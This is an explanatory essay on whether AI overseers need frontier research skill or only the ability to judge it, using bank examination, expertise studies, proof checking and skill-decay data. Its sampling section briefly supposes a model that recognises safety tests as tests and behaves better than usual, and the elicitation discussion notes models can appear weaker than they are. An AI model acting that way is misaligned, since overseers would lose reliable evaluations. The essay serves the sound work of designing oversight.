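# Whether an AI overseer needs frontier-current expertise or only evaluative competence

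## What an AI overseer does and what it might need to know

An AI overseer is a public body, or an outside body acting for one, that tests, inspects or regulates the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Several governments have set up such bodies since 2023. People disagree about whether their staff must be able to do current frontier research themselves or only to judge it. Bank examiners, the public officials who check whether banks obey the law and avoid unsafe practices, supervise traders and financial engineers at the largest banks without being required to know how to trade. An AI overseer's staff might likewise be able to judge work they could not produce. If they need to be capable of frontier research, they will be expensive to hire, and their expertise will soon be out of date if the field moves fast enough.

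Three AI overseers matter most here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and studies their risks but has no regulatory powers of its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

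### The bank examiner's job

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Curry (2012), then head of the OCC, told a House committee that the agency kept examiners on site at each of the 19 largest banking companies, including about 65 at JPMorgan Chase. The examiners concentrated on the bank's own risk controls, because a large bank makes too many transactions to review each one, with millions a day. They read the reports that went to the board and executives, met the directors who chaired the audit and risk committees, and looked for trading outside approved limits and for models that had broken or had not been validated. When they found a weakness, they usually sent management a "matter requiring attention", a written demand for correction, and kept formal enforcement in reserve. Curry was answering for the supervision of JPMorgan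 after the trading loss known as the London Whale, when the system had visibly missed something, so this is an official's account of how it should work.

Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe the same job from inside the New York Fed. In 2014 its teams for the most important firms averaged twelve people each, plus about nine specialists in particular kinds of risk. Of the equivalent of 189 full-time staff working on those firms, 25 worked on single-firm examinations, while 113 did routine monitoring and other everyday work, such as meeting managers and reviewing internal reports and regular data. Examiners often put the same question to several people at a bank, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They also ask managers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An examiner can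 ask that without knowing how to price a derivative. It is less clear whether that examiner can tell a sound answer from a merely fluent one, and much of the argument about AI overseers depends on this question.

None of these activities requires trading. The OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), a handbook for examiners, calls for people with the knowledge and skills to evaluate a bank's condition accurately, identify its risks and communicate with its staff. These are skills for judging a bank, and someone could have them without ever having run a trading desk.

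A team of bank examiners knows a good deal about trading as well as auditing, even though its members need not be able to trade. The New York Fed's risk departments had the equivalent of 262 full-time staff in 2014, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. Of these, 66 worked on market and counterparty risk, some of them specialising in a single type of product such as foreign exchange or commodities, and 27 worked on the risks of banks' quantitative models. Staff seldom moved between risk departments because the work needed too much specialised knowledge. The senior officer leading a team typically had a background in supervision, technical expertise in the firm's main business, experience in the industry, or some mix of these.

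### "Effective challenge"

Bank supervisors have described what competent criticism of technical work should look like. Banks use quantitative models to price assets, approve loans and estimate losses, and a flawed model can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle. It defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get the model changed.

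According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when reviewers are separate from the people who built the model, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill, which the guidance calls necessary for a proper critique. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation and support from senior management. Without it, a reviewer can correctly identify a flaw and the bank can still keep using the model.

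The guidance addressed banks, and the challengers it referred to were mostly the bank's own reviewers or outsiders the bank brought in. These reviewers have modelling skills and are separate from the model's builders. Examiners check that the challenge takes place and has consequences, and they judge whether the arrangement works. Banking therefore relies on modelling skill as well as auditing skill. A government that copied only the examiners' role for AI would be relying on each developer to maintain capable and independent reviewers.

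On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance retains effective challenge, which now requires expertise, independence, and the organisational standing to bring about change. However, it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the guidance no longer includes the old detail on separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The call for technical knowledge and modelling expertise remains. The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving", so applying the bank supervisors'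 standard to frontier models means extending it to technology they chose to leave out.

The examiner's own job changed in the same month. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Federal Reserve staff to rely on a bank's internal audit to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, unless the audit function is missing or unsatisfactory or has not checked the fix. This moves examiners further from the technical work. But Guynn and Williams also warned them against spending excessive attention on procedures and documents that pose no material risk. Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention on safety grounds only if the deficiency has already done significant harm to the bank's finances or would create a significant probability of such harm if left alone. Estimating the probability and size of a loss takes more knowledge of the business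 than noticing a missing signature, so examiners arguably need better judgement about finance even though they do less checking.

### Two kinds of competence and eight tasks

Frontier-current expertise is the ability to do the work that research staff at leading AI developers do today, such as training a frontier model or inventing a better way to train one. Evaluative competence is the ability to judge such work by testing, auditing and questioning it, without being able to produce it.

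Most people fall between frontier-current expertise and purely evaluative competence. A researcher who left a leading developer eighteen months ago has hands-on experience but may not know this year's methods. An engineer who builds test software for new models every week knows how they behave now but may never have trained a large one. A career auditor who has spent two years working alongside such people can follow a test report and notice which question it leaves unanswered. An overseer hires teams, so it can fill different posts with people who have different mixes of the two, as the New York Fed does with its generalists and model-risk specialists. It is therefore more useful to ask how much current skill each task needs, and how many people must have it, than which kind of expert to hire.

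The tasks differ a good deal:

- Checking records against commitments: staff compare a developer's logs and documents with what the developer promised to do.
- Repeating a developer's tests: staff rerun a safety test and see whether they get the result the developer reported.
- Designing new tests: staff build a way to measure an ability or danger that existing tests miss.
- Elicitation: staff work to get a model to show its full ability in a test, for instance by giving it better instructions, tools or extra training.
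- Judging a safety argument: staff read a developer's case that a model is safe enough to use and look for the step that fails.
- Investigating incidents: staff establish, after something has gone wrong, what the model did and what the company knew.
- Setting thresholds: staff decide which level of ability should trigger extra safeguards or a delay.
- Foreseeing new risks: staff try to identify dangers before any test for them exists.

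Checking records is close to what a bank examiner does when comparing trades with approved limits. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities during testing, has no obvious counterpart in a bank. A loan book holds the same loans however clumsily the examiner asks about it, but a model can look weaker, and so safer, than it is if the tester is unskilled at elicitation.

### Who holds which view

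In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, von Knebel writes that the ability to anticipate novel risks "may only be possible for those in close proximity to frontier technology development". This tentative claim concerns only one of the eight tasks, but the brief also asserts more broadly that regulators who fall behind the leading edge become unable to ask critical questions of the companies they regulate. If that is right, an overseer must stay reasonably current to keep its evaluative competence. The brief does not measure how far behind is too far. Von Knebel also does not conclude that industry insiders should do the overseeing. Regulators who depend on companies for knowledge risk capture, meaning that they come to serve those companies' interests, and the brief's first recommendation is that governments pay for their own expertise.

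"Close proximity" could mean having the skill that comes from doing the research, or simply knowing what the companies have built. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) address the second meaning in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*. Developers may not disclose what the models they use only internally can do, so they propose that the US government survey developers every quarter about their most capable systems, including unreleased ones. Officials could learn about the frontier from such a survey without becoming researchers, although someone would still have to understand the answers.

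*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer in July 2026, argues instead that the US centre already has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. The centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline, but the evaluation seems to have had little effect on the decision. No company or federal agency is legally required to act on the centre's findings. In the terms of the 2011 guidance, the centre has competence but lacks influence, and hiring more researchers would not change that.

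Transformer's evidence for the expertise itself is thinner, resting mainly on the centre's reputation in Washington and its staff's careers. A comparison in the same article complicates the claim, because the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British institute is much larger and better funded, so the gap may reflect resources, but it may also reflect skill at particular kinds of testing or what each body was free to disclose.

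The view that auditing skill is enough has fewer outright defenders than the banking analogy might suggest. Its nearest named advocate is Wills, whose *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls for officials to have powers like those of bank supervisors to read internal documents, interview employees and delay the release of a model. Wills argues that supervision is well established in fields where companies know more than the government does, such as aviation, nuclear power and drug safety. On this view, an initial gap in knowledge is no reason to hold back, because supervisors build expertise by supervising. But Wills also says that the agency needs enough technical expertise to engage meaningfully with developers and must compete with industry for talent. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*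 (2025), recommends supervision only where it could achieve its objective. Supervision by staff who cannot follow a developer's reasoning would presumably fail that condition.

An essay that builds on Wills, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, comes closer to describing how the work would be divided. Supervisors would begin by auditing the developer's risk management and investigate further when something looked wrong, for example by trying to replicate a surprising safety test result. They would see the evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, including records of a model's written reasoning. The essay's author doubts that they would need to see the training algorithms. If so, they could do without much of what frontier researchers know, but someone on the staff would still have to be able to rerun a difficult test competently.

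The same essay identifies the weakest point in the analogy, which is that finance and nuclear power have widely agreed measures of risk, while AI has no agreed measure of how safe a model is. A bank can report its "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that its positions should exceed only rarely over a set period, and a nuclear plant can report the estimated frequency of damage to its reactor core. The essay treats the lack of such a measure for AI as a reason to prefer flexible supervision over fixed rules, which seems fair. But it also means that an AI overseer needs more than knowledge of audit procedure. A bank examiner can check whether the bank calculated an accepted measure properly and stayed within its limit, whereas an AI overseer must first decide whether the developer's test measures the danger at all.

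## Theories of judging work one could not do

### When checking is easier than finding

Some work is far easier to judge than to do. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both larger than one, whose product is 8,051. A person who tries the prime numbers in order will fail with 22 of them before reaching 83. Anyone given the answer, 83 times 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how the solver found it. Computer scientists call the class of problems like this one NP. In these problems, every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly.

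The definition of NP guarantees a quickly checkable proof when the answer is "yes", but not when it is "no". For example, the answer to whether 8,053 is composite is "no", so there is no pair of smaller factors to show as proof. The obvious way to check that it is prime is to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89. Shorter proofs exist, but following one takes some number theory.

An AI overseer will receive claims that a model can do something dangerous and claims that it cannot. A tester who says that a model can break into a protected computer can provide a log of the break-in, and a colleague who could never have planned it can rerun the steps to check that they work. A developer who says that a model cannot do this has only failed attempts as evidence, which may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers were poor at eliciting it. Staff with only evaluative competence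 should therefore be able to confirm many of the dangers that others have found. They will have much more trouble confirming that no danger remains, which is what a developer usually wants to establish before a release.

### The lattice-cryptography results

A case from November 2026 shows how much reviewers can judge with a good check, even when they did not do the work. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the results. Three of the papers support the security of lattice methods. The fourth describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice used in two US cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. About 70% of the browser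 traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, now relies on ML-KEM, so a practical attack would have been very serious.

Anthropic also released the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Lean accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so a reader who trusts the software does not have to follow the argument. Three independent researchers also confirmed the attack to reporters, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

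Someone still has to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy equations such as a³ + b³ = c³. A natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but a mistake in some other statement could lead Lean to confirm a theorem that nobody meant to prove. OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena notes that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For the lattice papers, Anthropic used AI models to compare the formal statements with the written ones.

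Mathematicians who use language models to write formal proofs face a choice similar to an AI overseer's. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise colleagues to let the models write the Lean code but to learn to read Lean statements themselves. This requires a narrow form of evaluative competence, since the mathematician no longer needs to be able to write the formal proof but must still be able to tell what it proves.

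Lean also could not show whether the attack endangered anyone's data. A panel of cryptographers addressed that question in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For lattices of a fixed rank (roughly, a fixed number of components), the attack's running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth, so making n larger adds less security than they had thought. But because the two standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, a theorem about growing n does not settle how safe they are. The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards.

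The panel's members used AI models to help them optimise the attack before making that estimate, so they did some of the attackers' work in order to judge it. They also had more time than the public timetable suggests, because Anthropic had shared the results with several of them on November 16, two weeks before publication. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced three days after publication that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, expected the full consequences for the standards to take "weeks or months to sort out, not days". The panel thinks that researchers will soon improve the attack. Software could easily check that the proof was valid, but working out what it meant in practice still took specialists close to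 the research.

All of these reviewers could see the work. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet and is unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. Outsiders cannot check a discovery while its details remain unpublished, even if the check would be easy for someone who had them.

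Most of what an AI overseer judges cannot be checked by anything like the proof checker Lean. A long argument that a model is safe to release may contain one bad step, and the reader has to be able to recognise the error wherever it falls. That can take nearly as much knowledge as writing the argument. Even in mathematics, errors get through when authors skip the formal check. Three papers in OpenAI's October release, all without Lean code, had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. When reviewers cannot test a claim, they tend to judge it by how convincing it sounds or who is making it. Some researchers hope to restore an easy check by having two models argue opposite sides before a less knowledgeable judge.

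### Learning the language without the practice

Sociologists of science have a different account, in which someone can judge work they cannot do by learning to talk and reason like the people who do it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) wanted a theory of expertise for public decisions, because governments often have to act before scientists agree. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language and reasoning without the ability to practise it. People acquire this fluency by spending a long time among practitioners, as Collins did among physicists searching for gravitational waves. He could discuss their problems but could not do their calculations or help build their instruments.

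In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans added other ways of judging. Technical connoisseurs, such as wine critics or clients who have dealt with many architects, can tell good work from bad without being able to produce it. Referred expertise is experience from one field applied to another, as when a scientist goes on to manage a project in a neighbouring discipline. In AI oversight, a former chip designer could bring referred expertise, and an official who had read fifty safety reports might become something of a connoisseur of them. Only interactional expertise requires an overseer to spend time with the people who train the models.

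The sociologists ran imitation games to test whether people can become fluent in a group's language without sharing its practical experience. In these games, a judge questions a genuine member of the group and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart by their answers. The early experiments included colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, judges could not distinguish people well socialised in a group's language from people with full practical experience, but could distinguish those who were poorly socialised.

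*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins, a sociologist, took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine others in the field then read both sets of answers without names and tried to identify the sociologist's. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

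The rules of the test helped the sociologist. Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* thought the ban revealed the test's weakness, since one equation would have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not use mathematics when they discuss papers or judge grant proposals, and that many hardly need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental physicist in the field, who replied that mathematics was central to his work. The test therefore suggests that an official overseeing AI could learn to hold a sensible technical conversation with a developer's researchers, but it provides little evidence about whether the official could find a mistake in their code or statistics.

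Collins and Evans reprint part of an argument from 2000 that better illustrates what fluency can do. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, told Collins that no unknown source of noise would stop its four-kilometre detectors from reaching the planned sensitivity. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise low enough, and the extra length would provide the remaining gain in sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling". It had not, and the large detectors would need it to get enough light. Barish agreed that the change could introduce new noise, but he considered this an engineering problem, not a fundamental one.

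Collins had found the weak point in an extrapolation without being able to do the physics. An overseer's staff could similarly question a developer who uses tests on a small model to infer that a larger one is safe. But Collins had based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so a practitioner had shown him which point to question. He also accepted that the decision about the detectors belonged to Barish, who had to answer for it. He thought people like himself might deserve more influence if public health depended on the physics, because they could draw attention to doubts that the scientists had learned to live with. The public has at least as direct an interest in AI safety.

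### Who can recognise a good answer

In 2015 Collins repeated the experiment with eight new questions and more people. Three gravitational-wave physicists answered them, as did Collins, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who had written it, so the maximum total was 32. The table gives the average totals Collins reports. The last column comes from two physicists in unrelated fields whom he asked later.

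| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by physicists in unrelated fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

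For an overseer, the marks matter more than Collins's own success, because an examiner who asks a good question still has to recognise a sound answer. Here that ability declined with distance from the field. Specialists separated the experts from the rest by at least six points. Social scientists who knew something of the subject put the groups in roughly the right order, but with smaller gaps. The other social scientists gave everyone almost the same mark. If the same holds for AI, an auditor with no exposure to frontier research could interview a developer's staff diligently and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

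Each outside group had only two markers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They are still relevant to another of the Physics World reviewer's objections, that a physicist from a different field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a fluent sociologist would. The two outside physicists did not do well as a pair, but one of them gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everybody else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins was puzzled and wondered whether writing style was the cause. Experience of doing physics may also have let this marker see something that fluency had hidden, and two markers are too few to tell which explanation is right. Marking short answers is also easier than refereeing a paper, where the referee may have to check a derivation.

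### How much contact is enough, and how long it lasts

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) argued that Collins and Evans had changed the meaning of interactional expertise by defining it as success in an imitation game. They preferred a looser definition from 2002, which required only that a person could interact "interestingly" with the specialists, because it would recognise what a wider range of people can contribute to research. Collins and Evans replied that passing the game had never been a requirement, and that it may be an impossibly high standard for most people. They still refused to loosen the definition. Parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism had strong views and an enormous stake in the question, but Collins and Evans did not want the definition to count them as technical experts.

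Goddiksen (2014) raised a similar complaint about the imitation game and, according to Collins and Evans, treated classroom teaching as a source of interactional expertise. Collins and Evans replied that a class gives students expertise in science as teachers present it, which is very different from science at the frontier. Goddiksen also challenged their claim that interactional expertise is parasitic, meaning that it fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work.

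Part of this dispute is about who gets to define a word, but the part about classrooms matters for an overseer, since a course in machine learning takes much less time than years of contact with developers. Collins and Evans do not say how much contact would be enough. They mention the ten fairly intense years Collins spent with the physicists and the one or two years more usual for fieldworkers, and leave it to anyone who claims the expertise to state their own figure.

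The evidence that fluency lapses is stronger, because the 2015 test recorded a lapse. By then Collins had attended only about one physics meeting a year for three or four years. One question was why a future detector should go underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, and he marked down the physicists' answers for not saying so. The physicists were correct, since research over the previous decade had shown that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change. He knew his expertise was fading and had taken the test to see whether it would show, yet he still believed this answer was right until many inquiries afterwards proved him wrong. An overseer's staff might be just as confident in an outdated answer, and would be less likely to check.

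Collins thought he could repair gaps like this one with a short conversation. He worried more about losing his sense of whose opinions to take seriously. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people and knew only about 20 of them, where a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. His usual example is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose earlier claims of detection had lost him his colleagues' trust. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read it. Someone who knew physics only from publications could have taken it for a major discovery.

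The contact that keeps such knowledge fresh can also make overseers sympathetic to the people they oversee. Collins writes of the physicists, "I got to like them and like their project." That is mostly an advantage for a sociologist, but an official who came to feel that way about an AI developer would have taken a step towards regulatory capture, a risk regulators will recognise.

### Choosing which experts to believe

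A reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) complained that the theory does not help an official decide which experts to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had addressed that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked what evidence a novice could use, without becoming an expert too, to judge between two experts who disagree. He identified five sources: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, the experts' credentials and reputation among specialists, their interests and biases, and their track records.

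Several of these lose much of their value when almost all the experts work for the companies under supervision. Agreement among experts is an example, because Goldman showed that extra experts add weight only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call a model safe when it is safe as when it is not. One such verdict doubles the odds that the model is safe, and three independent verdicts multiply the odds by eight. If the second and third experts just repeat the first expert's verdict, the three together only double the odds. Researchers at rival developers are more independent than that, but many learned the same methods and rely on the same published tests, so three of their verdicts would multiply the odds by something between two and eight.

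Credentials have a similar weakness. In a field where a job at a leading developer is the most impressive credential, the best-qualified witnesses have the most to lose from regulation. Checking for conflicts of interest helps a novice choose between two experts when only one has a conflict. Goldman worried about biases that run through a whole field, which leave the novice no unbiased expert to compare with the rest. Competition between developers helps a little, because each might gain from exposing a rival's mistake, but not a mistake they all make.

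Experts' arguments can still help a novice if someone argues back. A novice may be unable to judge a technical premise but can notice that one side has answered every objection and the other has ignored them. Goldman warned that a quick, polished performance is a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The flat marks from Collins's outsiders suggest he was right. A developer's safety case normally reaches the overseer unopposed, so the overseer would have to appoint an opponent with enough current knowledge to raise the right objections.

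Track records are the best evidence for judging experts whose work one cannot follow. Goldman's example was an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A novice cannot follow the calculation but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Similarly, an overseer could ask a developer to write down, before an outside test, what share of attacks a safeguard will block, and then compare the forecast with the result. It would not matter who employed the forecaster. Over a few releases, the overseer would learn whose predictions to trust without understanding how they were made. The method works poorly for rare disasters, because there is no record to check until one has happened, and a company that forecast well for last year's models may do worse with a new design.

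### What a sample can catch

For some tasks, an overseer can inspect the evidence directly instead of relying on experts. Suppose a developer keeps a large file of safety-test records and 5% of them are false. If staff draw 60 at random and can recognise a false record, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. They can do this without knowing how to train a model. If false records were rarer, at 1% of the file, staff would need to check 299 to have the same chance.

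The calculation assumes that the staff always recognise a false record. If they recognise one with probability d, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 60 becomes 1 − (1 − 0.05d)^60. It falls to 78% when d is 0.5 and to 26% when d is 0.1. A larger sample can make up for this as long as the misses are independent. When d is 0.1, a sample of 598 brings the chance back to 95%.

When the checklist omits the kind of fault present, d is zero and the formula gives zero for any sample size. Staff might confirm that every record has a date, a score and a signature, but miss that the model had recognised the tests as tests and behaved better than usual. All the records would pass, whether staff looked at 60 or the whole file. US securities examiners left a similar gap when they never confirmed the fraudster Bernard Madoff's trades with an outside party. Someone has to know enough about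 current models to add the missing question, but the people who then check the records can know a good deal less.

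## Measurements of how fast machine-learning knowledge goes out of date

Whoever writes an overseer's checklists needs up-to-date knowledge of the models, and how often they must renew it depends on how fast it goes out of date. No study seems to have measured that rate directly for machine learning. Researchers might measure it by testing former staff of leading developers on the tasks that current staff do, then retesting them after six months, a year and two years. So far, they have instead measured things that ought to change with expertise, such as the skills that employers advertise for, the age of the papers that scientists cite, and how long a model or a test stays in use.

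People often express how fast knowledge goes out of date as a half-life, the time after which half of what someone knows about a field no longer applies. If the half-life is h years and the decay is steady, the fraction that still applies after t years is 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of two and a half years, a quarter of what an expert knew would still apply five years after they stopped learning.

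### What employers ask for and pay for

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market data company, had gathered them from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites and sorted their wording into 15,003 skills. Deming and Noray called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and was absent, or at most a twentieth as common, in 2007. They called it old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or fallen to a fifth of its 2007 frequency by 2019. They compared advertisements for the same occupation, from the same employer, in the same city, so that they would not mistake a change in who was advertising for a change in skills.

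The skills employers asked for changed faster in computing than in most other work. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with 29% of all advertisements and less than 20% in education and law. About 16% of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash or the Solaris operating system. In technical occupations, about 41% of advertisements asked for a new skill whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with twelve years' experience, so the experienced workers must have learned these skills after they started work.

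Earnings show a similar pattern. In US census surveys from 2009 to 2017, graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. Deming and Noray explain the decline with a model in which workers learn on the job while some of what they know becomes obsolete. Earnings in year t are proportional to (H + (t − 1)a)(1 − Δ)^(t − 1), where H is what a graduate learned at university, a is the amount they learn in each year of work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. If H is 1 and a is 0.1, ten years of work double what the graduate has learned. Earnings over those ten years rise by 63% if 2% of tasks are new each year, but fall by 13% if 8% are new.

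The shrinking premium reflects what is left after people have spent years retraining, so it is not a depreciation rate for knowledge. Deming and Noray acknowledge that promotion ladders and differences in training also affect it. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. They found that the extra pay for a degree leading to faster-changing jobs (by one standard deviation) fell from 30% at age 24 to 20% at age 50. When they left out education graduates, it fell from 52% to 16%. The data also cover technical workers in general and stop in 2019. Only about a fifth of advertisements for science and technology jobs that year mentioned machine learning or AI, and very few of those jobs can have involved training frontier models.

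More recent research on AI jobs has not filled the gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), a study of online vacancies, assumes that firms' AI capability depreciates by 15% a year and checks that its results hold at 20% and 30%. These rates correspond to half-lives of 4.3, 3.1 and 1.9 years. The study takes them from older research on intangible capital, which includes patents and know-how, rather than measuring them, and this limits their use for estimating how fast an overseer's knowledge goes out of date.

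### The two-and-a-half-year claim

Consultants and journalists often state that technical skills have a half-life of about two and a half years. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) repeats the figure to explain why AI courses need to be produced faster. The figure's best-known appearance is in *Reskilling in the Age of AI* (Tamayo, Doumi and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2023), which puts the average half-life of skills at under five years and, according to Augustine's summary (2024), as low as two and a half in some technology fields. BCG, the consulting firm that worked on the research with a Harvard group, describes it as interviews with leaders at almost 40 organisations. Such interviews can show how companies retrain people, but they can't measure how fast knowledge decays.

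The five-year figure is older. *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*, written for IBM in 2019 by LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues, gave the half-life of a learned skill as five years and "even shorter for technical skills", citing only a blog post, the World Economic Forum's *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017). *Employers Need to Broaden Strategies to Close Skills Gap*, a news article from the human-resources association SHRM, then presented the half-life as a finding from IBM's survey of more than 5,250 executives, so it looked like survey data. Lustig's *Job Half Life* credits the five-year figure to the writers John Seely Brown and Douglas Thomas. The figure of two and a half years may be just half of five, since BCG wrote "half that in some tech fields".

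Other people have published different numbers with equal confidence. In *Your Tech Skills Have a Two Year Half-Life*, itwbennett reports that Eric Bloom, an IT leadership coach, gave technical skills a half-life of two years, though he meant how marketable they were. In *What AI in the Workforce Actually Means for Your Organization*, Gartner projects that the half-life will fall from eight years to as little as two by 2030. Matthew Daniel, who worked on talent strategy at the training company Guild Education, called the statistic "garbage" in a RedThread Research podcast. He seems to be right that it isn't based on any measurement.

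A half-life of two and a half years also fits badly with the job advertisements. It would leave about 4% of a skill's value after the twelve years from 2007 to 2019. Even a five-year half-life would leave only 19%, just under the one-fifth at which Deming and Noray counted a skill as old. If demand had fallen that fast, nearly every computing advertisement from 2007 should have listed an obsolete skill, but 84% listed none. The comparison is rough, because employers can keep asking for "JavaScript" while the knowledge it requires changes. Still, the figure's appearance in several places is not a good reason for an overseer to plan its hiring around it.

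### The age of the work that researchers cite

The idea that knowledge has a half-life has been used more carefully in the study of publications. Burton and Kebler coined the term "half-life" for academic literature in 1960, according to *Keeping Score* (2025). If researchers in a field mostly cite recent papers, older papers may have stopped being useful to them.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, measured the age of the work cited in about 300,000 papers posted to a large preprint server between 2013 and 2022. NLP is natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. The table gives the average and median age in years for three AI fields and two others.

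| Field | Average, 2013 | Average, 2022 | Median, 2013 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7 | 4 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 7 | 4 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 10 |

A fast-growing field has more recent papers to cite, even if its old papers are as useful as ever, so newer citations don't by themselves show that machine-learning knowledge expires in a few years while statistics lasts for decades. Nguyen and Eger think that the speed of the field explains the trend towards newer citations. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues disagree in *Citation Amnesia* (2024). They sampled a database of about 240 million papers and found that citation age had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning.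 After they adjusted for the number of papers, the fall in language processing was still 10.4%.

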